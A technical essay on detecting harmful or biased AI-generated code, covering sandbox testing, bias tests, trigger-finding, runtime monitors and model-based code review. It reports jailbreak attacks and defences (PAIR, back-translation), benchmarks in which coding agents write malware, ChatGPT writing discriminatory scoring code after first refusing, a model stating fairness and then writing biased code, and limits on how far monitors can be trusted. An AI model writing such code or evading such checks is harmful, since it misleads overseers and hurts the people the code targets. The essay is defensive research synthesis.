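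Package malware also does different harm from malware that a user requests from a model. It attacks the developer who installs it, and about 65% of the packages in the npm study both collected data and sent it away. A user who asks for ransomware wants to attack someone else, and may want a program that never uses the network. None of the study's 11 categories of behaviour covers encrypting a victim's files for ransom. The study's low scores for credential theft may be more relevant. Guo and colleagues attribute them to legitimate login software using the same functions as credential stealers. Backup tools and ransomware overlap in the same way.

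Only part of IntelGuard's method applies to generated code. A guard could retrieve known malicious programs and compare new code with them. But IntelGuard also checks whether a package's behaviour matches its stated purpose. For generated code, the stated purpose is whatever the user wrote in the request, so this check would let a cover story influence the verdict again.

Generated code is also often incomplete. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SymLift*, cut 600 test programs down to a single function each. All of the full programs compiled, but only 12% of the fragments did. CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, can read code without compiling it and still found every function. But the share of functions in which it could link any value to a later use fell from 82% to 66%. Taint analysis depends on these links. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) describes generated C and C++ files that the analysis couldn't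 process because they were empty, contained syntax errors or used unsupported libraries.

Static analysis can miss flaws even when the code is complete. Chen, Xu and colleagues ran CodeQL on 1,200 AI-generated programs that compiled and had known security flaws, and it identified the flaw in only 198. The flaws were accidental bugs, which CodeQL is designed to find, rather than malicious code, though it may have lacked suitable rules for some of them.

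Analysers designed for unfinished code can outperform standard ones. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used static analysis to correct programs while a model was still writing them. Without an analyser, 54.7% of the programs were secure. Bandit and Semgrep each raised this to 62.7%, while CodeQL timed out. An analyser adapted to partial programs raised it to 80.7% using existing rules from the same three tools, so the improvement came from handling incomplete code. Missing code can be a bigger problem when checking for malicious functionality. If a fragment calls a function named "store_key" that the user intends to write later, no analyser can tell where the key will go.

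## Running the code and observing what it does

A program that calls a missing function such as "store_key" won't run, so a tester has to complete it first. The tester can then ignore the names, the comments and the request, and judge the program only by its inputs and outputs, which is input-output analysis in the strict sense.

### A test run, step by step

A typical test goes as follows:

1. Complete the program by installing the libraries it needs, adding a line that calls its main function, and writing stand-ins for missing parts. A stand-in for "store_key" could simply record whatever it receives.
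2. Set up a sandbox with decoy files, fake accounts, and a fake server that answers network requests.
3. Choose the inputs.
4. Run the program and record its outputs, every file it creates, changes or deletes, and every network request.
5. Compare the record with a rule.

For the file-encryption program from the opening example, the inputs might be a folder of 20 decoy documents and a location on a second decoy drive. After the run, the folder contains 20 encrypted files and no originals, and the key is on the second drive. The tester is able to restore the documents using only what is left on the two drives, so the program passes a rule that the files' owner must be able to get them back.

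The version that sends its key to a fixed web address fails the same rule. The fake server receives the key, but nothing on either drive can decrypt the files, so the documents are lost.

This rule works whatever names the program uses and whether it deletes or overwrites the originals. It would also block a backup tool with a bug that saves the wrong key, which is reasonable because the owner loses the files either way. But a company's backup tool that keeps its keys on the company's own server would fail too, unless the tester counts that server among the places the owner can reach. The first version passes for both the extortionist and the backup user.

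Recording what a program does is usually easier than deciding which behavior to flag. Packj's run-time mode, for example, flagged most of the benign npm packages because it treated ordinary operations as suspicious. The result can also depend on how the tester fills in missing parts of the program. If the stand-in for "store_key" threw the key away, a harmless backup tool would appear to destroy files.

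Running a program can reveal behavior that many disguises hide from static analysis. If a program assembles the command "remove" from "re" and "move", it still deletes the file, and the sandbox records the deletion. Code that the program downloads is harder to observe, because a fake server can record which address the program contacted but can't supply what the real server would have sent. Connecting the sandbox to the internet solves this, but the program could then attack someone from the sandbox.

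### Changing one fact about a person

Tests work best when the tester can choose every input and the rule being checked concerns only the outputs, as with a function that scores people.

On 4 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi posted several programs it had written for him. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* gives the best-known request, for a Python function to check whether someone would be a good scientist, given their race and gender. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a news report from the time, describes the resulting program as favouring white men and excluding everyone else. ChatGPT would refuse to tell a racist joke, but Piantadosi told The Daily Beast, in *OpenAI's Impressive New Chatbot Isn't Immune to Racism* (2022), that it was "happy to write horrible stuff" when asked for a table or a program.

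Two or three runs expose a function that discriminates by race and gender. It returns "yes" for a white man, but "no" when the tester changes only the race or only the gender. The tester doesn't need to know who asked for the function or why.

In this case the request was suspicious too, because it named race and gender. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023) reports that a version of ChatGPT from 30 January 2023 answered the same request by explaining that race and gender don't affect whether someone is a good scientist. But a request can look neutral. A reporter for The Intercept (2022) asked ChatGPT for a way to determine which air travellers present a security risk, without mentioning nationality, and it wrote code that raised the score of travellers from Syria, Iraq, Afghanistan or North Korea. Sometimes it refused because such a program would be discriminatory, then wrote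 the same code when the reporter repeated the request.

ChatGPT's demonstration gave a score of 3 to an American who had visited Syria and Iraq, and 4 to a Syrian. The two imaginary travellers also differed in age and travel history, so the scores don't isolate the effect of nationality. A proper test would keep both the same.

Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, define the test formally. Let p be a protected attribute, such as race, and let n stand for all the other inputs. A function f is biased if, for some n and two values p and p′:

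f(n, p) ≠ f(n, p′)

Their system, Solar, gives a model a programming task and then generates tests of this kind for the code. In one task, the model must write a function that selects people suitable for journalism. A biased solution returns "yes" if the person has a journalism degree and their gender is not "transgender". Solar creates people who differ only in gender, runs the function on each, and flags the function if the answers differ.

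The other inputs matter even in this short example. The task allows two degrees, journalism and communication, and the biased function rejects everyone with a communication degree. A tester who changed the gender of a communication graduate would get "no" every time and conclude that the function was fair.

Rabbi and colleagues had four models write five programs for each of 343 tasks. The table gives the share of runnable programs that failed the test.

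| Model | Any of seven attributes | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Codechat-bison (Google) | 40.1% | 14.7% | 10.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.3% | 10.9% | 7.8% |

The other five attributes were age, religion, education, employment status and marital status. Using such attributes is sometimes appropriate. The benchmark lists age as relevant to licences, and a program that schedules cancer screening should account for sex. The test shows that an attribute changes the result, but someone still has to decide which attributes may change it in a given task.

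Asking for fairness didn't reliably reduce bias, so such a request is weak evidence that the resulting program is fair. When the prompt included instructions to think step by step and ensure fairness, the overall rate of biased code rose from 60.6% to 72.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 40.1% to 55.5% for Codechat-bison, and changed little for the other two models.

These four models are old. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine others, all fairly small and some of them newer, on writing programs for hiring, college admission and medical treatment. On average, 64% of the programs were biased when the models wrote code immediately, and 40% when they reasoned first. The effect varied widely between models. The rate for Qwen3-32B fell from 56% to 7%, but the rate for the smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 60% to 64%. One model reasoned that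 it should avoid disadvantaging any group, then wrote code that gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from a minority.

Sun and colleagues used static analysis instead of running the programs, because tests might not reach every relevant branch, as with the communication graduates. Their method looks for conditions that change a person's score, but it recognises only score changes written in the forms it expects. A test run can detect bias however the code is written, if the tester tries the right people.

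Both methods are harder to apply when the generated program learns its rules from data. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models for programs that train a statistical model to predict, for example, whether someone will repay a loan. About 88% of these programs used a given sensitive attribute for the prediction, compared with about 59% when the team asked for simple if-statements. The language models selected among the columns of data instead of keeping them all. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of the irrelevant ones, such as favourite colour.

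A program that learns its scoring rule from data has no rule to test until someone trains it, so a tester has to supply data and run the training before checking whether changing a person's race changes their score. If the tester makes up data in which race makes no difference, the test may find nothing, although the same program trained on a bank's records would discriminate. Bui and colleagues therefore count the use of a sensitive attribute as a risk of discrimination. Leaving the attribute out doesn't remove the risk entirely, because a postcode can stand in for race, and changing only the race wouldn't reveal this.

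A function can also pass the test and still be harmful. Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for a program to decide whether a person should be tortured, and the program it wrote answered yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran. A version that answered yes for everyone would pass, because it would treat all nationalities alike.

### How much a clean test proves

In the printed version of the journalism task, a person is described by gender (five options), degree (two), level of communication skill (two) and religion (five). That makes 100 possible people, so a tester can try them all. With all seven protected attributes there would be 200,000, which is still feasible for such a short function. Most programs accept far too many inputs to try them all, so the tester has to take a sample.

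Suppose a share e of all inputs triggers harm, and the tester tries k inputs at random. The probability that every test misses the harm is:

P(all k tests are clean) = (1 − e)^k

If a program does harm on 1% of random inputs, the probability that 300 random tests all come back clean is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. 300 clean results therefore give 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below about 1%. More generally, k clean tests put the rate below about 3/k at the same confidence, so reducing the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. Even 1% may be too much, since a program that processes 10,000 random inputs a day would then do harm about 100 times a day.

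Random testing finds common faults well but is almost useless against a deliberately rare trigger. If a program does harm for only one value of a 32-bit number, the probability e that a random test triggers the harm is 1/2^32. A million tests would have only about a 0.02% chance of finding that value, and an even chance would require nearly 3 billion.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a program is due to delete files on a certain date, 300 runs on the same afternoon are little better than one, because they all use the same date. Some programs also check for signs of a test environment and behave differently if they find them. Every run in the sandbox may then be clean, however large k is. Testers can make the sandbox more realistic or compare runs in different environments, but neither guarantees that a program will behave as it would in real use.

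### Solving for the trigger

A trigger that random tests would almost never find may be easy to calculate from the code. Take this program, whose input is a whole number below 2^32:

```
1. read n
2. set m to 3n + 7
3. if m = 3,000,000,007: delete the folder
   otherwise:            print m
```

Symbolic execution runs a program with an unknown in place of the input. Suppose a program takes a number n, computes m = 3n + 7, and deletes a folder if m is 3,000,000,007. Symbolic execution records m as the formula 3n + 7, follows both branches, and notes what must be true on each. On the branch that deletes the folder, 3n + 7 must equal 3,000,000,007, so a solver finds that n = 1,000,000,000. The tester then runs the program on that number in a sandbox and sees the deletion.

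*Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley et al., 2008) applied the idea to malware with a system called MineSweeper. It mixes symbolic and ordinary execution, so that it only has to represent values as formulas if they might depend on a trigger. In a presentation of the work, Marinescu lists the system clock, keyboard input and network messages among the possible sources of triggers. In many cases, including several real malware samples, MineSweeper could detect that a program had hidden behaviour, determine the conditions for it, and find inputs that set it off.

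The method can stall for several reasons. The number of paths can again grow too fast, because a loop that depends on the input adds a new path for each possible number of repetitions. The equation for a branch may also be too hard to solve. For instance, if a program compares a cryptographic hash of its input with a stored value, finding the trigger from the code means breaking the hash. In other cases the trigger is a message from a server, and the code that would run afterwards isn't in the program.

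Even then, the analysis can report a branch it couldn't reach. A strict guard could block the program for that reason, but it would also block ordinary password checks, which compare hashes in the same way.

Finding a trigger doesn't show that it is malicious, since a backup tool that deletes copies after 30 days also acts on a date. *Towards Semi-automated Detection of Trigger-based Behavior for Software Security Assurance* (2017) describes a system that produces suspicious test cases that need further investigation. *Malware MultiVerse* (2021) notes that none of the earlier systems it reviewed was fully automatic. According to *TriggerScope*, a paper on hidden triggers in Android apps, malicious logic is very hard to identify without a specification of what the app should normally do. For newly generated code, the closest thing to a specification is the user's request, which may hide the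 code's real purpose.

### Benchmarks that run the code

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested coding agents by checking what had happened on the machine. The models it used are long out of date, but its design is still a clear example of how to judge code by running it.

The first part of the benchmark asks agents to carry out risky operations in 25 scenarios, such as deleting a sensitive file, stopping an important process or running code with a known security flaw. The team wrote or generated 30 Python programs for each scenario, then had GPT-4 translate them into Bash commands and ordinary English. This produced 4,050 test cases. Each case runs in its own sandboxed container with the files, websites and processes the program needs.

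A separate script checks the result of each case. If the task was to delete the file that lists the system's user accounts, the script checks inside the container for that file after the agent has finished. If the task was to fetch a harmful web page, the script searches the output for text that the team had put on a page of its own. It then records whether the agent refused, tried but failed, or caused the harm. The team preferred scripts to having a language model judge the results because a model can misjudge an agent's record, and the evidence may be missing from that record.

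Before testing any agent, the researchers ran the Python programs themselves to confirm that they did the intended harm and that the scripts detected that harm. This makes the results reliable, but the method depends on knowing the harm in advance. A guard that receives an unfamiliar program has no specific file to check, so it needs broader rules, such as the one about restoring the owner's documents.

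The second part covers requests for malware and checks what the code does less strictly. Each of its 160 prompts contains the start of a Python function and a description of what it should do. GPT-4 scores each response from 0 for a refusal to 5 for complete code, and a compiler checks whether the code runs. VirusTotal, a service that submits files to many antivirus scanners, is used to check whether any scanner recognises the code. The team did not write tests for the malware's functions because such open-ended programs are hard to test.

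Results differed sharply between judges. GPT-4 scored DeepSeekCoder's accuracy at 49.4% when it answered directly and 79.4% when it worked as an agent. But the agent could see its score and revise the code, so part of the gain may come from fitting the code to the judge's scoring. VirusTotal flagged at most 5.6% of any system's programs. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that generated malware was much less malicious than human-written malware. That may be true, but newly written code also has no known signature for the scanners to match.

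JAWS-Bench, a later benchmark introduced in *Breaking the Code* (2025), checks in four stages whether the agent complied, whether the response achieves the harmful goal, whether the code has valid syntax, and whether it runs. The agents accepted 61% of the plain written requests, but only 27% resulted in code that ran from start to finish, according to Young and Moody. When the agents worked in a project with several existing files, 32% resulted in ready-to-use code. Counting only acceptances would therefore greatly overstate how much working malware the agents produced.

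*CodeMimicry* (2026) reports that 97.1% of the Python programs from successful attacks on eight models ran in a sandbox. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one from JAWS-Bench, which counts all requests rather than only the successful ones and uses different tasks.

Code that runs without an error may still do nothing, for example if it defines a function but never calls it. A program may also crash only because the sandbox lacks a library, which the user may be able to fix in a minute. A guard should therefore treat a failed run as missing evidence, not as proof that the program is safe.

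### Stopping a program as it acts

A monitor watches a program as it runs and decides whether to allow each action just before it happens. Unlike a test before delivery, it doesn't have to predict what the program will do on inputs nobody has tried. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of lecture slides, states that this works only if the monitor gains control at every relevant event, can block the event, and is protected from tampering.

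*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, meaning rules whose violation occurs at a definite point in the run and can't be undone later. One example is "Never send a message after reading the password file." To enforce this rule, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read the file and, if it has, stop the program when it tries to send a message.

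"Eventually save the key" is not a safety property, because a program that hasn't saved the key yet may still do so. A monitor also can't enforce the rule that a hiring program must treat men and women alike, because each run may look normal on its own and the unfairness appears only when someone compares two runs. Detecting it requires the earlier test, in which the tester changes one attribute at a time.

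In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) corrected and refined this account. A violation may occur at a definite point and still be impossible to recognise, so an algorithm must also be able to compute the monitor's test. They also studied program rewriting, which changes a program before it runs so that it obeys a policy. The wrapper described earlier, which checks each action of the program inside it, is an example.

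Let Bad be the set of forbidden sequences of actions, including every longer sequence that begins with a forbidden one. An exact monitor stops a program before any action that would make its sequence of actions forbidden, and otherwise lets it continue. Amer and colleagues' Theorem 2 is that an exact monitor exists if and only if Bad is decidable.

If Bad is decidable, the monitor can run the algorithm that decides Bad before each action. Conversely, anyone with an exact monitor can decide whether a sequence is forbidden by giving the monitor the actions one at a time and checking whether it rejects any.

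The condition is easy to meet when the policy is a list of harmful actions, such as erasing a disk, because the monitor only has to check whether the next action is on the list. The earlier program W(M) erases the disk if M halts. No guard can decide for every M whether W(M) will ever erase the disk, but a monitor can let W(M) run for any length of time and block the erase command if it comes.

The timing of the block matters. Suppose the policy forbids sending a key to an unknown address, and the monitor stops the second version of the encryption program at step 5. By then the program has encrypted every file and deleted the originals, and the only key is in its memory. Stopping the program destroys the key, so the owner loses the files even though the monitor enforced its policy exactly.

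A better policy would forbid deleting any original until the key is saved to the owner's drive. This would stop both versions before they delete any originals. The model could make the first version acceptable by moving step 5 ahead of step 2. Amer and colleagues also note that monitors that can suppress or insert actions can enforce more policies than those that can only stop a program. For example, such a monitor could copy each file to a safe place before allowing its deletion.

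An exact monitor enforces only the policy it is given, so someone still has to list the right actions. Sometimes no suitable list exists, because the operations are ordinary and the harm lies in what the program writes. For example, a program that writes a phishing email to a file performs the same actions as one that writes a shopping list.

Monitoring also requires control of the machine that runs the code. A company that runs an agent's code on its own servers can observe and block every action there. If a user copies a program from a chat window and runs it at home, the company can't see what the program does. The last action it can stop is the delivery of the program, and the monitor has to decide whether to allow that by evaluating the program's text. Amer and colleagues prove that if the policy on programs is undecidable, no exact monitor exists for this case.

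## Using a language model to read the code

A developer who can't watch a program run on a user's computer can have a language model read the code before delivery. Like static analysis, this can cover branches that no test run would reach, and it can work on incomplete code. A language model can also judge the text a program writes, so it could tell a phishing email from a shopping list. But names and comments in the code can mislead it. Results also depend on how a tool organises the reading, as the gap between IntelGuard and SocketAI on the npm packages showed.

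### Describing first, judging second

One procedure keeps the request away from the verdict:

1. An ordinary program removes the comments and replaces the names of variables and functions with neutral labels. It leaves the names of library functions alone, because these determine what the code does.
2. A model that hasn't seen the request describes what the code reads, writes, deletes and sends, and under which conditions.
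3. Another model, or the same one in a fresh session, compares the description with a written policy. It sees neither the request nor the code.
4. The guard passes the program, blocks it or sends it for further tests.

After the first step, the file-encryption program from the opening example might look like this:

```
1. set v1 to a random key
2. for each v2 in input_1:
3.     write encrypt(v2, v1) to a new file
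4.     delete v2
5. write v1 to input_2
```

Ideally, the model would describe the program as replacing every file in a folder with an encrypted copy and saving the key to a location the user supplies. The backup user and the extortionist would get the same description, whatever names the original code used. For the version that sends its only key to a fixed web address, the description would include the address, so a policy could block that version.

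The describing model should report the code's operations without guessing their purpose. If it writes "backup tool", the judging model may react to that label. Because the work is split, the judging model also can't recover a detail that the description leaves out. If the description mentions that a program deletes temporary files but not that it deletes everything else on 1 January, the judging model will miss the problem under any policy.

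### Predicting outputs, comparing purposes and guessing the request

A guard can also have the model predict what the code would return or do for a specific input, rather than describe the code. For the biased journalism function, the guard could compare the predictions for two people who differ only in gender. This doesn't require a sandbox, and if the code does run, a tester can check the predictions.

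Another variant compares the description with the user's stated purpose. This lets the request influence the judgment again, so a guard should treat a mismatch as a reason for suspicion but not treat a match as evidence that the program is harmless.

Back-translation infers a request that could have produced a given response. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a defence for chatbots. The chatbot first answers the user's prompt. A second model is given only the answer and infers the request behind it, choosing the most harmful one if several would fit. The chatbot then receives the inferred request, and if it refuses, the user gets a refusal too. The inferred request should lack the disguise that got the original past the chatbot's safety training.

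A bad guess could block a harmless answer, so the system also checks how well the guess fits. It computes how probable the chatbot would find its own answer if the guess had been the prompt:

l = (1/N) × Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁)

Here S′ is the guessed request, Oᵢ is the i-th token of the original answer, and the sum covers the first N tokens. If l falls below a threshold, the system discards the guess and returns the answer.

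The team tested the defence on models from 2023. One of the attacks, PAIR, automatically rewrites a prompt until it works. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 withstood 36% of these attacks and the open model Vicuna-13B 8%. Back-translation raised these figures to 88% and 94%. Asking GPT-3.5 to rate the harmfulness of its own answer raised its figure to only 66%. When the attack could adapt to back-translation, the defence held in 76% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 56% for Vicuna. The scoring was generous because a GPT-4 judge rated harmfulness from 1 to 10, and any score below 10 counted as a successful defence.

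The method would work poorly on dual-use code. If a model had to name the most harmful request that could have produced the file-encryption program, it would probably guess ransomware, and the user who wanted the program for backups would get a refusal. The check on l wouldn't prevent this, because the program fits that guess well.

Back-translation also works only if the chatbot refuses the guessed request. Wang and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench, and models nearly always refuse AdvBench's plain prompts. But in RMCBench, models usually complied when a request described malware without a giveaway word. If the guessed request were worded that way, the chatbot would often write the program again. A written policy doesn't depend on which requests a particular model refuses.

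### Whether models follow the behaviour or the names

All of these methods assume that a model can work out what code does even when its names suggest something else. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested this by asking models to predict the exact output of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions for a given input. Each function came in five versions that behaved identically. The table shows the share of correct answers for the two strongest models and for 50 computer science students who did the same task in an earlier study.

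| Version of the code | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 45.0% | 40.5% |
| Meaningless names | 64.2% | 44.0% | 38.7% |
| Misleading names | 51.8% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| Scrambled order of steps | 57.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% |
| Meaningless names and scrambled order | 56.2% | 33.0% | 31.1% |

Misleading names lowered the stronger model's accuracy by 12 points and the students' by 2.5. The model's drop came mostly from JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, compared with 70% to 65% in Python. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the originals, but that may be chance, since there were only 50 students in all. Meaningless names did not lower the model's accuracy, which supports the first step of the procedure, because a guard that erases names loses little and avoids a source of error.

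The models were also highly confident in some of their wrong answers. When the new names were far from the original meaning and the model's uncertainty was concentrated on those names, accuracy fell to 21%, and one answer in ten was both wrong and unusually confident. Le and colleagues warn that harmless-sounding names in malware could similarly lead a model to infer that the code is safe.

The models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Recent large models are much better at working out what code does, provided they reason before answering. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes a test with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to hard competition problems. The models couldn't run code. They predicted each program's final output for two inputs, one that led to a short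 run and one that led to a longer run. They also predicted the values of certain variables during and just after a loop in the longer run.

| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
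| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

A guard that turns reasoning off to save money would therefore lose most of this ability. Even with reasoning, the models did far worse on one large routine from a software library that solves network problems. The best model got 6 of 120 answers right, and the others got none.

Checking a program for harm is often easier than predicting its exact output. To find out that a program deletes files, a model only has to notice the deletion and the conditions that trigger it. But if the harm depends on the result of a long calculation, a guard should run the code or use symbolic execution, because a model may get the calculation wrong.

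Large models can also give different answers for programs that behave the same. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected about four differently written solutions to each of 60 programming problems and asked eight models to predict their outputs. GPT-5 was right on 95.4% of the solutions on average, but it got every solution right for only 84.6% of the problems. For Claude 4.5, the figures were 89.8% and 65.9%. *CoRE* treats this gap as a sign that the models lack robustness. However, if errors were independent across solutions, a model with 95.4% accuracy would get all four or so solutions right for roughly 82% of the problems. So the gap alone doesn't show that writing style confuses the models.

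Gao and colleagues found that models typically did best on code from their own family, with OpenAI's models scoring 98.2% on OpenAI code. A guard from the same family as the model that wrote the program might therefore read it more accurately. They also found that a model that gets a program's output right may still be wrong about how the program reached it. GPT-5 correctly answered 19% of questions about intermediate values without writing out its reasoning, and 65% with step-by-step reasoning. Describing a program's behaviour requires those intermediate steps, so the model should reason through the code before describing it.

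### When rewriting helps and when it hurts

A guard could have a model restore obfuscated code to a readable form before judging it. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined whether this helps by having seven models translate short programs from four languages into Python, then running the translations to see whether they worked. GPT-4.1 succeeded with 92.9% of the plain programs and 90.0% of the obfuscated ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B did slightly better on obfuscated code, at 90.5% compared with 88.3%.

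The obfuscation was fairly mild, with renaming, removed formatting and added code that never runs, but no scrambling of the order of steps. A model can also translate code line by line without understanding the program's overall purpose. Still, the result suggests that strong models can follow what short programs do without familiar names.

Having the same model restore the obfuscated code first fixed some failures but caused others. With GPT-4.1, it fixed 69.8% of the cases that had failed because of obfuscation, but caused failures in 8.4% of the cases that had succeeded despite it. The second group was far larger, so even a low failure rate there could cancel out the gains. With CodeLlama-7B, restoration fixed 32.2% of the first group and caused failures in 33.5% of the second.

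A restored program can also look right when it is wrong. According to *Stage-Supervised Latent Reasoning for Single-Shot JavaScript Deobfuscation* (2026), earlier work found that general-purpose models often turn complex JavaScript into plausible code that doesn't compile or no longer behaves the same. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, reports that misleading names can remain after the model has cleaned up the code. These are good reasons to use an ordinary program to rename identifiers and to keep the original code for test runs.

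Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, applied 19 obfuscation techniques to code with known security flaws and tested 15 models and two coding agents on it. Some techniques lowered detection, while others raised it by removing misleading cues. Detection fell most with virtualisation, which replaces a program with invented instructions and an interpreter that carries them out, and with mixing programming languages.

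Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were unstable in these tests, but much larger models brought diminishing returns. Reasoning models did better on plain code but, surprisingly, were more sensitive to obfuscation. The task was to find accidental flaws, so the results may not apply exactly to malicious code, but they suggest testing each simplification on the guard's own model before relying on it.

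### Verdicts and explanations on malicious packages

Detecting harmful code takes more than working out what harmless test functions return. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on real malware. In one task, the models decided whether a file was malicious. In the other, they identified which of 47 listed signs of malice a package showed, such as hidden code execution or sending data away.

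The models rarely missed malicious files but often flagged harmless ones. The team tried each model with several prompts and randomness settings. In 51% of these combinations, most of the flagged files were harmless, while the model missed more than half of the malicious files in only 1.6%. The average F1 score per model ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, with GPT-4.1 scoring highest. A plain instruction gave an average F1 of 0.74, but adding worked examples reduced it to 0.23, close to the score of about 0.18 that flagging every file would have achieved.

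These scores come from only 10 malicious and 93 benign files. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes with most prompts, but by the 3/k rule from the previous section, zero false alarms on 93 files only shows that the false positive rate is probably below about 3%.

Naming the signs of malice was much harder. Across 370 malicious packages, 70% of the signs that models named were correct, but the models found only 41% of the signs present. They recognised 71% of shell commands, but only 19% of cases in which code suppressed error messages to hide a failed attack. They often mistook an ordinary download for the delivery of malware. Only 0.3% of responses listed exactly the right signs, although 92% included at least one correct sign.

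Some of these errors are weak evidence of how well a model reads code. A model can recognise that a package's name imitates a popular one only if it knows which packages are popular. The reference labels were also sometimes wrong. In one package, they marked an attack that would never run because it was in a comment, while the model had found a malicious command that would run.

Even so, the results are a reason for caution about the describe-then-judge procedure. A model can reach the right verdict after spotting one suspicious line, but a description has to include every important action. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to pick out packages for human review, but not trusting the models' explanations.

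### Two systems that gather evidence

CHASE, the Toda and Mori system mentioned earlier, tries to make explanations more reliable by dividing the work. A supervising model reads the code, makes a plan and hands out tasks. One worker model decodes hidden text, and another looks up web addresses and downloads what they contain. Ordinary software handles steps such as decryption, where one wrong character would ruin the result. The supervisor revises its plan after each answer and writes a report at the end. In one case, the decoding worker found a Dropbox link inside a scrambled command. The supervisor then dropped a planned step and had the web worker investigate the link, which seven security vendors had already flagged.

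Toda and Mori tested CHASE on 500 malicious and 2,500 benign PyPI packages. On the first run, it flagged 492 of the malicious packages and ran out of time on the other eight, so recall was 98.4%. It wrongly flagged two of the 2,475 benign packages it finished, or 0.08%. In both cases, it classified insecure code as malicious. One of the packages read its version number by executing another file, which is bad practice but not an attack. The median analysis took about four and a half minutes.

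CHASE examined only the installation script, the package's start-up file and the files it loads. According to an earlier study, 87.6% of malicious packages start their attack during installation or loading. CHASE may also have benefited from web searches, because other people had already identified the malicious packages and could have reported the addresses in them, whereas code that a model has just written has no such record. CHASE's reports were less impressive than its verdicts. Three security professionals rated their accuracy at 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 on average, and the reports tended to exaggerate the risks in benign code.

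Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) describes a system that comes closer to judging a program without knowledge of the request. The system receives a compiled program with no information about its origin or purpose. Standard tools first identify the file type and reconstruct the order in which the program's parts can run. A language model then uses other tools to find and summarise the key functions, and each result goes into a log of evidence. A separate validator can check the claims in the draft report against this log, using statements from human experts. The system then classifies the file as malicious or benign.

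One file in the tests was a tool for disabling antivirus software. Project Ire found the functions that search for antivirus programs and stop them. Its report also described another function as meant to hinder analysis, but the validator marked that claim as unsupported. Project Ire correctly classified a different file as malicious, but the capability-intent gap remained, because it couldn't determine whether the file's functions for sending commands to devices were malicious without more context.

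On Windows drivers, the system caught 83% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign ones. Microsoft then tried it on nearly 4,000 files that none of the company's automated tools could classify. Recall fell to 26%, and the false positive rate rose to 4%. Precision was still 89%, but these figures together imply that more than half of the files were malicious. The table shows what the same error rates would mean if malicious files were rare. It includes GuardDog, which Toda and Mori ran on the same packages as CHASE.

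| System and test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 10 in 10,000 were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE, PyPI packages | 98.4% | 0.08% | About 55% |
| GuardDog, the same packages | 85.4% | 8.2% | About 1% |
| Project Ire, Windows drivers | 83% | 2% | About 4% |
| Project Ire, unclassified files | 26% | 4% | Under 1% |

The figure for CHASE depends on two false alarms, so the true precision could be considerably higher or lower. The two systems also analysed different kinds of files, so the table doesn't show which is better. The choice of files matters a lot, since Project Ire's recall fell by more than two thirds on the difficult ones.

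### Protecting the model that reads the code

Text inside a file can interfere with a model that reads it, as the security company ESET reported in September 2026, so a guard has to treat the code as untrusted.

The usual precaution is to separate data from instructions by putting the guard's rules in the system prompt and the code in a marked field that the model should only describe. This helps, but according to ESET, today's models have no dependable boundary between the two. The design should therefore limit the damage if the separation fails. The describing model doesn't need permission to approve anything. It can fill in a fixed form, with entries for files deleted or addresses contacted, so that the judging model never sees the code's own words. CHASE similarly gives each worker only the information its task requires, so that one model's mistake is less likely to spread.

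Removing comments helps for the same reason and doesn't affect what the program does. The guard should still check the comments separately if it delivers them, because they may contain slurs or other harmful text. Text that the program uses, such as a file name or an error message, is harder to remove because it is part of the program's behaviour. An ordinary program can replace long passages with a label and pass the originals to a separate check.

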